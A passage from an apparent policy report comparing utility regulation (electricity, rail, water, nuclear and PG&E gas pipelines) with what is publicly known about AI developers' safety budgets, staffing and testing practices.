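| Peru | 2004 | no data | 32.0 | unknown | no data | 15.0 | unknown |

Power supply became much more reliable in Colombia and Ecuador, while Panama's power cuts became almost twice as long and as frequent. Brazil, which supplied 63 of the 143 companies, reduced its hours without power by only about 5%. Peru's 15 companies appear only in the average for the period after regulation. Ecuador adopted its rule in 2018 and the data end in 2019, so its figures for that period cover two years at most, and much of its improvement may have come before the rule.

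A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because countries may adopt quality rules when service is at its worst. For their preferred estimate, Weiss and colleagues therefore compare each company with its own past and allow for a steady trend over time. They estimate that the rules led to about 18 fewer hours without power and about 18 fewer power cuts a year. To correct for the timing of the rules, they predict it from the number of electricity customers in each country. But that number tends to rise along with incomes and investment, which could improve service without any rule. The estimated effect is also larger than Brazil's average before regulation, so it cannot describe a typical Brazilian company. The study supports the view that quality rules help, but the 40% and 45% falls are a poor guide to how much.

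Publication of companies' results on the regulator's website had no consistent effect. In one version of the analysis, it was associated with about 21 fewer hours without power a year. When Weiss and colleagues compared each company only with its own past, publication was associated with 23 more hours. They suggest that companies may have less incentive to improve once the data are public. Better record-keeping could also raise the recorded hours even if service had not worsened. The study gives little support to the idea that disclosure works without a financial penalty, which matters for AI laws that rely mainly on published reports.

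### How an Italian company responded to rewards and penalties

Cambini and colleagues studied what Enel Distribuzione, which distributed 86% of Italy's electricity, did with its money after it received a reward or paid a penalty. Their data cover 115 of the company's local zones from 2004 to 2009. The regulator set each district a yearly target for the average time a customer spent without power. Enel received money for beating a target and paid for missing it, at rates taken from a survey of what customers would pay for better service. The scheme cost the average household about €2 a year.

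In the quarter of zones with the longest power cuts, penalties led to more investment the following year. Doubling the average penalty raised yearly investment from 5.8% to about 6.2% of the value of the zone's equipment. Rewards had a similar effect only in the quarter of zones with the best service, and neither had a clear effect in the middle half. Yet rewards were common everywhere, and even in the worst zones they equalled 9.5% of investment. Customers therefore paid a good deal for rewards that did not change the company's investment the following year, although the prospect of a reward may have encouraged earlier improvements.

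Cambini and colleagues found no clear effect on operating costs, which include maintenance. A likely reason is that Italian price regulation capped operating costs but passed the cost of capital on to customers with a fixed return, so Enel could recover the cost of a new cable more easily than the cost of an extra inspection. The accounts also combined preventive maintenance with emergency repairs, so it was impossible to tell from the data whether Enel cut preventive work. A zone where Enel neglected maintenance could have had higher operating costs, because more power cuts mean more repairs.

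All the zones belonged to one company under one scheme, so the study cannot show what Enel would have done without the scheme. The statistical test shows that payments came before changes in investment, but does not prove that they caused them. Research on Norway also raises doubt about whether companies act in time. *Incentives to quality and investment* (2016), the published version of the Italian study, reports in a note that Poudineh and Jamasb found Norwegian distributors invested mainly in response to power cuts in the same period and less to prevent future ones.

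### Railtrack before the Hatfield crash

A worn rail can carry trains for years, so it may not show up in performance figures as quickly as a power cut does. Railtrack, which owned Britain's tracks and signals after the break-up of British Rail, became a private company in 1996. The rail regulator had already set the charges that train operators would pay Railtrack until 2001, cutting them by 8% at first and then by 2% a year after inflation. Railtrack had to compensate operators when its faults delayed their trains, so delays cost it money immediately, but postponing a rail replacement cost it nothing until the rail caused trouble.

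One warning was the number of broken rails. Railtrack recorded more than 900 in 1998–99, well above the level of a few years earlier. Another came in April 2000, when the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, published *Ensuring that Railtrack Maintain and Renew the Railway Network*. The office reported that the regulator lacked adequate information about the network's condition. Railtrack itself had no complete register of its equipment.

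On 17 October 2000 a rail shattered under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Passing wheels had covered the rail with fine cracks. Engineers had known for months that it needed replacing, and the new rail was already lying beside the track. Some people in the industry therefore knew about the problem, but passengers and the public did not. Railtrack did not know how many other rails were cracked, so it imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits, and train services were in disarray for months. The government put the company into administration a year later.

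Railtrack argued that the charges set by the regulator had left it too little money for an old network with growing traffic. The regulator argued that Railtrack had received money for renewals and had fallen behind on them. These claims could both be true, since a company may receive too little for the work that is needed and still do less than it was paid for. The regulator's next settlement, published within days of the crash, allowed a large increase in spending. This suggests that the earlier sums were no longer enough, but it doesn't show what Railtrack should have done with them.

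The price control was also only one of several possible causes. Railtrack had inherited worn track from British Rail, had lost many experienced engineers, relied on outside contractors for maintenance, and needed several companies to coordinate on each job. A single case cannot separate these causes, but it does show that a regulator can monitor delays closely while knowing little about the condition of the rails, and that a company can lose track of its own shortfall. A frontier developer that ran fewer security reviews might similarly lose track of how exposed it was.

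### Pipes and pumps in England

Water pipes wear out even more slowly. A company that replaces 0.2% of its pipes each year would need 500 years to replace them all, yet skipping a year of replacements would barely change the number of leaks the next year. Capital maintenance is spending that keeps long-lived equipment in working order. Ofwat has set five-year price limits for the privatised English water companies, which keep part of any underspend.

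The companies say that Ofwat underfunded this work. Ofwat bases its estimates of reasonable costs largely on what companies spent in the past. If many pipes and treatment works reach the end of their lives together, those estimates will be too low. Ofwat replies that it sets an overall allowance and companies decide how to spend it. Some companies replaced fewer pipes than customers had already paid for, so Ofwat argues that charging customers again for the same work would be unfair.

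A regulator that bases allowances on past spending can build underinvestment into them. Suppose an adequate programme costs each of ten companies $100 million a year, but nine of them spend only $80 million. If the regulator sets the next allowance at the average, each company will get $82 million, which is too little for an adequate programme, and the company that did the full work will look wasteful. A regulator that judged a frontier developer's safety resources by its competitors' spending could make the same mistake.

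The Independent Water Commission, led by Jon Cunliffe, recommended in its *Final Report* (2025) that companies map their equipment and assess its condition, and that the industry adopt national, forward-looking standards for resilience. It also called for a single new regulator to supervise individual companies more closely. Better records would let a regulator compare the condition of a network with the money spent on it, though they would not show who was to blame for past neglect.

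The government accepted the central recommendation on the day of publication, in July 2025, and said it would abolish Ofwat. Its white paper of January 2026, *A New Vision for Water*, proposed that the new regulator have a chief engineer and regularly check pipes, pumps and other equipment, which ministers compared to the annual roadworthiness test for cars. These plans would shift the regulator's attention from the results of maintenance to the condition of the equipment itself. They are too recent to show whether such checks work.

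### Safer reactors after deregulation

American nuclear power is the best evidence against the view that stronger incentives to save money must reduce safety that is hard to observe. Utilities under cost-of-service regulation sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors, mostly between 1999 and 2007, to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The new owners kept any savings, so critics feared that they would cut spending on safety.

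*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. The measures included unplanned events that can lead to an accident, fires, serious enforcement actions by the federal safety regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not deteriorate after the transfers, and it improved on several measures. The reactors also produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012) had earlier estimated that operating performance improved by about 10%, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service.

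Running time and safety may rise together because stopping a reactor is expensive. Its fuel is cheap, and most of its other costs continue when it is idle. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, an owner that sells at market prices loses almost $1 million in revenue each day the reactor is idle. Many faults that threaten safety also shut the reactor down, and the regulator can order an unsafe plant to close, so preventing those faults protects the owner's income. Under cost-of-service regulation, by contrast, customers had paid much of the cost of a poorly run plant.

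The two aims can still conflict when an inspection requires a shutdown. In 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio persuaded the federal regulator to let it postpone an inspection for several weeks. When workers examined the reactor in early 2002, they found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant stayed closed for two years. The operator misjudged the risk even though it had a strong financial reason to avoid such a long closure.

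Hausman's results depend on unusual conditions. The federal safety regulator supervised reactors under both kinds of owner and had inspectors at every plant. The new owners often ran several reactors and may have been better managers, so price incentives may not be the only cause of the improvement. The study also measured warning signs, and none of its reactors had a catastrophic accident, so Hausman could not measure whether the chance of one changed.

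The closest parallel for AI developers is with safety problems that interrupt a profitable service. A developer that loses money whenever its models go offline has a reason to prevent attacks and failures that would take them down. That reason doesn't apply to an undetected model theft or a dangerous ability that no test had found, because neither would interrupt the service. More testing before release would delay income, like the Davis-Besse inspection.

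### What penalties protected

The case for penalties rests mainly on the American electricity study, where power cuts lengthened under incentive regulation but not under plans that made poor service costly. Evidence from Italy also suggests that penalties can move money towards the worst-served areas. The telephone results suggest that measuring a failure does not always prevent it, since companies kept fewer appointments even though researchers could see the figures. Penalties also have to be large enough. Research on Britain by Jamasb, Orea and Pollitt (2012), cited by Weiss and colleagues, concluded that payments for fewer interruptions were too small to bring service to its most efficient level. Finally, penalties work only if companies report accurate figures, and Southern Water, an English company, misreported the performance of its sewage works.

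There is much less evidence on unmeasured quality, and it comes from a biased selection of cases. Investigators studied Railtrack's records closely because people died at Hatfield. Companies that postponed similar work without an accident attracted less attention, as did companies that maintained their equipment well under price caps. Neglect can also occur under cost-of-service regulation, as it did on the gas pipelines of the Californian utility PG&E. The evidence therefore shows that a company can hide a dangerous backlog under a price cap, but not how often that happens or how much the cap adds to the risk.

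The electricity studies also do not show whether penalties for power cuts drew money away from work that nobody measured, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. Finding out would require data on the condition of equipment before it fails, such as the data Ofgem now collects through its measure of asset risk. For AI, the cautious inference is that fines for late incident reports or missing evaluations would probably lead developers to file more reports on time and complete more of the evaluations. The utility evidence does not show whether a developer would pay for this by cutting its less visible safety work.

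## Evidence from cost-of-service regulation: gas leaks, surplus capital and unspent maintenance money

Cost-of-service regulation has not always prevented the kind of neglect that preceded the Hatfield crash, even though a company that recovers everything it spends on maintenance should gain nothing by skipping it. American gas utilities have worked under this system for decades, yet they have left leaks unrepaired that would have been cheap to fix, and PG&E in California cut back its pipeline inspections in the years before a fatal explosion. Part of the reason is that regulators treat costs differently. Shareholders earn a return on new equipment, customers pay for leaked gas, and the money for repairs depends on a forecast that may be several years old.

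### A return on equipment but not on upkeep

Under cost-of-service regulation, a in the formula R = a + bC is the return on capital, which stays fixed only while the company's capital stays the same. To calculate it, the regulator adds up the value of the pipes, wires, trucks and buildings the company owns (its rate base) and multiplies the total by an approved rate of return. A utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an approved rate of 8% may collect $800 million a year to pay its lenders and shareholders.

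Let K be the rate base, s the approved rate and r the return that investors actually require. The company's profit beyond what its investors require is then

(s − r)K

Customers repay running costs without a margin, so the company earns no profit on them. If its allowed return on capital is higher than its cost of capital, the company profits from enlarging its capital base. With a gap of one percentage point, a new pipeline costing $100 million earns an extra $1 million in its first year. Spending the same $100 million on inspecting and repairing old pipes earns nothing extra, even if it would prevent more accidents. This bias toward capital spending is called the Averch–Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962.

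Economists long regarded the evidence for the effect as weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, looked for it in four decades of rate cases at all the major American electricity and gas utilities. They used a standard financial formula that links returns to risk to estimate the return shareholders required on their money. Regulators had approved returns one to five percentage points higher. Regulators also tended to approve whole-number percentages, although a fraction of a point can cost customers millions of dollars.

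Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that a utility's capital assets rose by 3–4% when the gap between its approved and required returns widened by one percentage point. They found no clear evidence that total operating costs rose as well. Averch and Johnson's theory predicts this pattern, but it does not show that utilities cut maintenance to pay for new equipment. The estimate mostly compares each company with its own past, so other changes over the same years, such as in a company's need to modernise, could explain part of the rise in assets.

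The extra equipment is also a fairly small part of the bill. Excess returns cost American customers about $7 billion a year on average, within a range of $3 billion to $11 billion, and most of that came from the higher return itself. Other factors, such as difficulty getting permits, can leave a utility with too little equipment. The Averch–Johnson effect therefore helps predict which kind of spending a utility will favour, but it cannot show whether upkeep falls short, which gas leaks test more directly.

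### Leaks that would have paid for their own repair

A gas distributor that wanted to keep its total costs down would repair leaks until saving another thousand cubic feet of gas cost as much as buying it. *Price Regulation and Environmental Externalities* (Hausman and Muehlenbachs, 2016) checked whether American distributors did this between 1995 and 2013 by comparing what they spent to save gas with what the gas was worth.

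| Cost or benefit | Dollars per thousand cubic feet |
|---|---|
| Spending on leak repair | well under 5 |
| Price of gas to investor-owned distributors, average for 1995–2013 | 7.14 |
| Average price of gas to distributors in 2015 | 4.25 |
| Climate damage avoided | about 27 |
| Explosion damage avoided | less than 2.74 |
| Spending on pipe replacement | 48 to 211 |

Companies spent less on repairs than the saved gas was worth, so they were leaving leaks that were worth fixing for the value of the gas alone. The loss to society was several times greater because natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Yet they spent at least $48 to save the same amount of gas by replacing pipes.

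Simply comparing repair spending with leaks could mislead, because companies have to spend more when leaks are bad. Hausman and Muehlenbachs therefore isolated the effect of spending on leaks by using differences in the old pipes companies had inherited and changes in federal pipeline rules. They calculated the replacement figures differently, from the cost per mile of new pipe and assumptions about how much the old pipe leaked and how long the new pipe would last. The range is wide because those numbers vary from place to place. New pipe also lowers the risk of explosions, and replacing old pipe early passed a cost-benefit test under some assumptions. The high replacement figures therefore do not prove that all the replacement was wasteful, and they are more open to other explanations than the finding about repairs.

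Hausman and Muehlenbachs attribute the neglect of repairs largely to distributors being able to charge customers for lost gas, which many regulators still allow. In 1935 the US Supreme Court accepted that some loss was unavoidable however carefully a company worked.

Suppose a leak loses a million cubic feet of gas a year, worth $5,000, and would cost $3,000 to repair. If the company fixes the leak, its customers save the $5,000, while the company pays the $3,000 from a maintenance allowance that will not change until the next rate case. If it leaves the leak alone, it keeps the $3,000 and customers pay for the lost gas. The leak also causes about $27,000 a year in climate damage, which neither the company nor its customers are charged for. If the regulator repaid the $3,000 immediately, the company would break even on the repair but still have no financial reason to look for leaks. Replacing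 the pipe, by contrast, would add to the rate base and earn the company a return.

Spending patterns fit this account. Spending moved with features of regulation and showed little connection to the price of gas, which changed a great deal over the period. A company that bore the cost of lost gas would have repaired more leaks when gas was expensive. But Hausman and Muehlenbachs had no unregulated distributors for comparison, because every American gas distributor is either price-regulated or run by government. Managers may also have overlooked leaks that were cheap to repair, though one would expect companies whose whole business is buying and delivering gas to notice them.

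This suggests that, for AI developers, it matters who pays for a failure as well as who pays to prevent it. If a government covered a developer's losses from model theft but left the developer to pay for security, the developer would be in the same position as the gas companies and would save money by tolerating weak defences.

### Pipeline money at PG&E

PG&E supplies gas and electricity in northern and central California. In 1985 its regulator, the CPUC, approved a 20-year plan to replace 2,467 miles of ageing gas pipe. By 1992 PG&E had not spent all the money approved for the plan, and a division that represented customers objected. The CPUC still granted PG&E's whole request and said it fervently hoped the company would spend the full amount on the plan. This history comes from the *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013), in which the CPUC's safety staff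 argued the case against PG&E.

PG&E replaced an average of 24 miles of its large transmission pipelines a year until 2000. It then moved the remaining miles into a new risk management programme, which it expected would save $60 million over the life of the original plan. Replacement fell to about four miles a year.

From 1997, settlements between PG&E and its customers, known as the Gas Accords, set the revenue of the company's gas transmission and storage business for several years at a time. PG&E supported its requests with forecasts of the work it would do, but the CPUC approved the settlements without saying how much of the revenue was for maintenance or new equipment. It stated those amounts only for 2004, when the parties argued the case in full. In other years, PG&E could spend less than it had forecast without breaking any explicit limit.

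Under this arrangement, the business's return on shareholders' money averaged 14.3% from 1999 to 2010, when the CPUC had authorised about 11%, according to *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012). Harpster, an accountant who audited the business for the CPUC's staff, calculated that this amounted to $435 million in surplus revenue. PG&E's own expert put the surplus at $479.5 million.

### The cuts before San Bruno

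A surplus does not prove neglect, but PG&E's internal documents point to pressure on maintenance. *Presiding Officer's Decision* (Wetzell, 2014), the ruling of the judge who heard the case, lists cuts that PG&E did not rebut. In 2008 managers approved a budget for maintenance projects 47% below what the gas transmission business had requested. In 2009 they set the budget for pipeline inspection and risk work 32% below the request. PG&E's own review had warned in 2007 that the level of funding at the time jeopardised long-term reliable operation. Without that warning, the budget gaps would be weak evidence, because departments often ask for more than they need.

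PG&E also cut back on its more thorough inspection method, which sends a device with hundreds of sensors through the inside of a pipeline. It inspected an average of 125 miles a year this way from 2005 to 2008, but only 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. On other pipelines it used a cheaper method, in which workers survey a line from above for likely corrosion and dig up selected spots. Its engineers had said they would "strongly prefer" the internal device for pipelines under higher stress. In 2010 PG&E adopted an initiative to postpone all pipeline projects to 2011 or later unless a code or contract required them.

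On 9 September 2010, one of PG&E's transmission pipelines burst in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. The section that burst already had a visible welding flaw when workers installed it in 1956. Federal investigators blamed poor quality control at the time and an inspection programme that later failed to find the flaw.

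It is hard to say how much the recent cuts contributed. PG&E considered preparing part of the pipeline for internal inspection in 2008 and again in 2010, but postponed the work, partly because it lacked engineering staff. The work would have covered only about the first 33 miles, and the flawed section lay beyond mile 39. A consultant for PG&E testified that budget limits had not changed any planned inspection of that section. The Consumer Protection and Safety Division replied that the plan itself was inadequate because PG&E had chosen the cheaper method from the start. Wetzell agreed that PG&E had broken federal rules by using a method that could not detect flaws in a pipe's seam.

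### How two experts counted the same money

Harpster's firm, Overland Consulting, published its audit of the transmission business in December 2011 and concluded that PG&E had spent less than the CPUC had approved. PG&E hired Matthew O'Loughlin of the consultancy Brattle to respond. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* reports that spending equalled or exceeded the approved amounts. After Harpster accepted several of O'Loughlin's corrections, the two sides' totals for 1997 to 2010 were as follows.

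| Expert | Type of spending | Actual | Approved, as estimated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpster | Operations and maintenance | $981m | $1,021m | −$40m |
| O'Loughlin | Operations and maintenance | $1,101m | $1,058m | +$43m |
| Harpster | Capital | $1,616m | $1,733m | −$117m |
| O'Loughlin | Capital | $1,617m | $1,355m | +$262m |

The experts agreed almost exactly on how much capital PG&E had spent. They disagreed about how much the CPUC had approved, since for 13 of the 14 years each had to infer the amount from settlements that did not state it. They also counted different operations and maintenance costs. O'Loughlin included the costs of sales and customer accounts, which Harpster left out because they had no bearing on pipeline safety. O'Loughlin also included about $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion. Harpster excluded this, reasoning that it resulted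 from PG&E's own violations.

Harpster and O'Loughlin differed most on capital spending from 2008 to 2010. Harpster relied mainly on forecasts that PG&E had submitted to the CPUC and estimated that the CPUC had approved $662 million. O'Loughlin worked backwards from the revenue in the settlement and arrived at $335 million. PG&E spent $610 million, so Harpster found a shortfall of about $52 million and O'Loughlin found an overspend of $275 million.

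Each method had a weakness. A settlement is a compromise, and a company may accept less revenue than its forecast would justify, so Harpster's forecasts could overstate what customers had paid for. But the Consumer Protection and Safety Division pointed out that PG&E could find no internal document showing that it had overspent by anything like $275 million. When PG&E estimated the approved amount from its own budgets, it got about $616 million, close to what it had spent. O'Loughlin's result also depended entirely on those three years. Over the other 11 years, the same figures imply that PG&E underspent on capital by about $13 million.

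Harpster's total also depended heavily on the choice of forecast for 2010 capital spending. PG&E's 2007 forecast was about $100 million. Harpster considered this unusually low and used $190 million, from a forecast PG&E filed in March 2010. With the earlier figure, the 14-year capital shortfall would drop from $117 million to about $26 million.

In the *Opening Brief of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2013), PG&E agreed that the business had earned more than its authorised return, but said that the CPUC had approved the incentives that made this possible and that much of the profit came from a competitive gas storage business. Harpster's own figures give this some support. Revenue from 1999 to 2010 was $244 million higher than expected, which would account for more than half of the $435 million surplus before counting any savings on maintenance. Harpster replied that most of the storage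 profit came from services that made heavy use of the transmission pipelines.

The experts largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than approved in 2004, the only year in which the CPUC had stated the amounts. Wetzell ruled that neither method could show underspending or overspending in any other year. PG&E's accounts did not separate safety-related maintenance from the rest, so the 2004 figure did not measure a cut in safety work.

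Wetzell nevertheless found that PG&E's budget cuts had been an unsafe practice and had broken state law from January 2008 until the explosion. He did not have to settle the disputed totals, because whether PG&E spent the approved amount is a separate question from whether it spent enough, as O'Loughlin had acknowledged under questioning. Wetzell relied on postponed projects, cheaper inspections, unrepaired leaks and the engineers' warnings. The safety staff had alleged unlawful cuts since 1998, but most of their evidence concerned the last three years.

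Overland's second audit covered the smaller distribution pipes that carry gas to homes. According to AP's *Audit*, a news report on the findings, PG&E failed to use over $50 million that it collected for improving this network between 1999 and 2010. From 2003 to 2010, the distribution business earned an average return of 12.7%, compared with an authorised 11.3%. Overland could not say exactly where the money had gone and blamed ineffective management, including poor records, training and supervision. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that it had recently spent more on improvements than it received from customers. The audit suggests that even an auditor with access to a company's books can find it hard to tell incompetence from deliberate cost-cutting.

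### A fixed price until the next rate case

American regulators usually base prices on a utility's costs in a single 12-month period, called a test year. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis explain that those costs apply until the next rate case, apart from items that update automatically. Because of this regulatory lag, b is zero for maintenance between rate cases, even though customers have paid for all the approved work. If the regulator allows $100 million a year for maintenance and the company spends $85 million, the company keeps the other $15 million each year.

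After four years the company has kept $60 million and has a backlog of work. The regulator then faces the same choice as Ofwat did with English water pipes. It can carry the underspending into the next allowance, or it can charge customers a second time for the work that was skipped. In 2004 the CPUC said that PG&E could spend its revenue as it saw fit but had no permission to postpone maintenance, and that customers should not pay again for work already authorised. Refusing to charge customers again is difficult when the neglected equipment is dangerous, because somebody has to pay for the repair.

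Utilities can also influence how long a fixed price lasts. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the time between rate cases was longer when the existing return favoured the company than when it did not. They did not study maintenance savings, but a company keeping such savings has the same reason to delay its next rate case.

A regulator that adopts a price cap knows it is rewarding cost-cutting and can add penalties for poor reliability. Under a nominal cost-of-service regime, officials may assume that the company is doing the work they approved. Safety audits could have corrected that assumption at PG&E, but auditors mainly reviewed procedures and records and did not dig up pipes to inspect them, according to the Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the CPUC's arm for representing customers. For six months, PG&E's inspection team spent about two thirds of its time preparing for one such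 audit, held in May 2010.

Public funding for AI safety could create a similar gap. Suppose a government gave a frontier developer $50 million in advance, based on the developer's forecast of its safety work, and let it keep whatever it did not spend. The developer would gain a dollar for every dollar it cut from safety work, even though the government had funded the entire safety budget.

### Taking back unspent money, or publishing it

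The most direct remedy is a one-way balancing account, which compares spending on a named purpose with the approved amount. If the company spends less, it returns the difference to customers. If it spends more, shareholders normally bear the excess. With an approved amount of A, the revenue for that purpose is

R = C when C is below A

R = A when C is A or more

The company therefore has b = 1 up to the approved amount and b = 0 beyond it. With $100 million approved, a company that spends $85 million returns $15 million, and one that spends $110 million loses $10 million. A two-way account also lets the company recover the extra $10 million, so b = 1 at every level of spending.

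A one-way account removes the profit from skipping approved work, but also from doing it more cheaply. A company that could complete everything for $85 million has no financial reason to do so and might spend the remaining $15 million on something of little use. The account does not show whether the work was good or whether the approved amount was enough. It may also shift the pressure to cut spending onto budgets without such protection. The same is true of a ring-fenced budget for AI safety.

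The CPUC had tried a weaker measure before the explosion. In 2007 it increased funding for replacing gas distribution pipes on condition that PG&E spend all of it on that programme. If PG&E fell short, it would have to explain why at its next rate case and might lose money. Overland's second audit later found unspent distribution money, but the total covered 12 years and included other work, so it does not show whether PG&E met this condition.

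In 2011 the CPUC then ordered PG&E to report publicly twice a year on its gas transmission and storage safety work. In the report covering the end of 2017, PG&E stated that it had budgeted about $1.5 billion for the business that year and spent $1.2 billion, in line with the funding the CPUC had approved. Spending was still about a fifth below the company's own budget, and totals like these do not show whether the work cost less than expected or was not done.

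The CPUC also began to ask for evidence of risk with requests for money. PG&E had to support its 2014 rate request with a risk assessment of its gas and electricity systems, and the CPUC brought the second Overland audit into the same case. Unlike a comparison of approved and actual spending, a risk assessment can show that an approved budget is too small.

In April 2015 the CPUC imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E's shareholders over its gas transmission system. The penalty consisted of $850 million for pipeline safety improvements, $400 million in credits on customers' bills, a $300 million fine and about $50 million for other safety measures. Most of the $850 million would go on equipment that PG&E could not add to its rate base and so could not profit from, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*. For that equipment, the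 order removed the reward that Averch and Johnson had described.

There is little evidence on whether these remedies worked. No study appears to have compared maintenance at similar utilities with and without one-way accounts or spending reports. PG&E's old pattern did not simply continue, at least for pipeline replacement. Between 2015 and 2018, the company spent more on this work than the CPUC had authorised, and the CPUC later excluded about $304 million of the extra spending from the rate base. The change could have resulted from the penalty, new testing rules, public anger or the return PG&E hoped to earn on the pipe, and the spending figures cannot separate these causes.

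On the day of the penalty, CPUC president Michael Picker said that safety citations against PG&E were rising and that a company earning $1.6 billion a year could shrug off fines (Knickmeyer, 2015, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline blast*). The rise in citations could reflect worse practice or closer inspection. The CPUC then drafted an order to investigate PG&E's culture, governance and operations, looking beyond individual accidents.

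## What is known about safety resources at AI companies

Both experts in the PG&E case could read the company's accounts, though they disagreed about how much the regulator had approved. Outsiders know much less about AI developers. No frontier developer appears to publish a yearly budget for safety work, so most of the evidence comes from voluntary disclosures, leaks and former employees. Developers have closed safety teams and weakened some promises, but they have also added expensive safeguards. The public figures don't show whether total safety work has risen or fallen.

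### Company accounts have no line for safety

The research group Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of three AI companies. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Category | Anthropic, full year | Minimax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
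| Other | included under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai had to publish detailed financial documents when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are estimates based on projections that the news site The Information reported in December 2025. None of the three columns has a line for safety. A safety researcher's salary would count as staff, an evaluation as research computing, and a filter on customers' requests as computing to serve customers. If Z.ai had moved $1 million of computing from evaluations to product training, its research computing would still have been $183 million.

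Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development computing for safety work from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This single percentage is the closest thing to a published safety budget. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures for developers to report, including how they divide their computing power.

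Six percent of the $4.1 billion in the table would be about $250 million. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the percentage covers one week of the following year, leaves out salaries, and relies on Anthropic's own judgment of what counted as safety. Percentages can also mislead about trends. If a developer doubled its total research computing and gave its safety teams 50% more computing, their share would fall from 6% to 4.5%. Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

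Staff numbers are even harder to find. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies twice a year, asked developers roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety research team. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting ten or more people at a centre that handles immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of them gave staff numbers.

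OpenAI's answers mentioned funding from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months, as the first part of a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". Some of this will support independent testing and safety research, but it does not show what OpenAI spends on the safety of its own models.

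### Grades that depend on disclosure

The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the developers answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is an average of the six area scores. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

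These grades measure practices and openness more than resources. The institute left out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely disclose it. It could not verify what companies reported and assumed that official documents were truthful. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, a policy position that has little to do with how well the company tests its models.

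A low grade can therefore mean either poor safety work or a lack of disclosure. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for example, but xAI also did not answer the survey. A developer that did a lot of safety work without publicising it would also score badly.

Outsiders can learn more about possible hidden cuts to safety work from individual survey answers than from the grades. OpenAI said that outside experts had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said that they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that they had tested. Google DeepMind reported very minor changes after testing, which it had not mentioned in its published summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro and which a customer could not have discovered by using the model.

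### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra computing. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

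OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. They explained a change in priorities but did not say how much computing power the team had received.

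OpenAI's promise is on record, but the claim that the company broke it rests on testimony. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and so owed the team 20 units over four years. It could have provided 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, a team that received 1–2% in its first year was on schedule when OpenAI closed it. An auditor with full access to OpenAI's records would still have had to decide what the company owed, as the experts at PG&E did.

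The promise covered only computing secured by July 2023, so it would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total computing as the company added more. If OpenAI later had 1,000 units, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total.

The testimony probably leaves out some people's views. At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was removing it. Such agreements can keep people quiet, so a lack of complaints from a developer's former staff is weak evidence that it funds safety well. The people who do speak may also be the most dissatisfied.

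### Shorter tests and closed teams

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on new models from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. A person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. To support its reply, OpenAI would need to show that its faster tests could find such capabilities.

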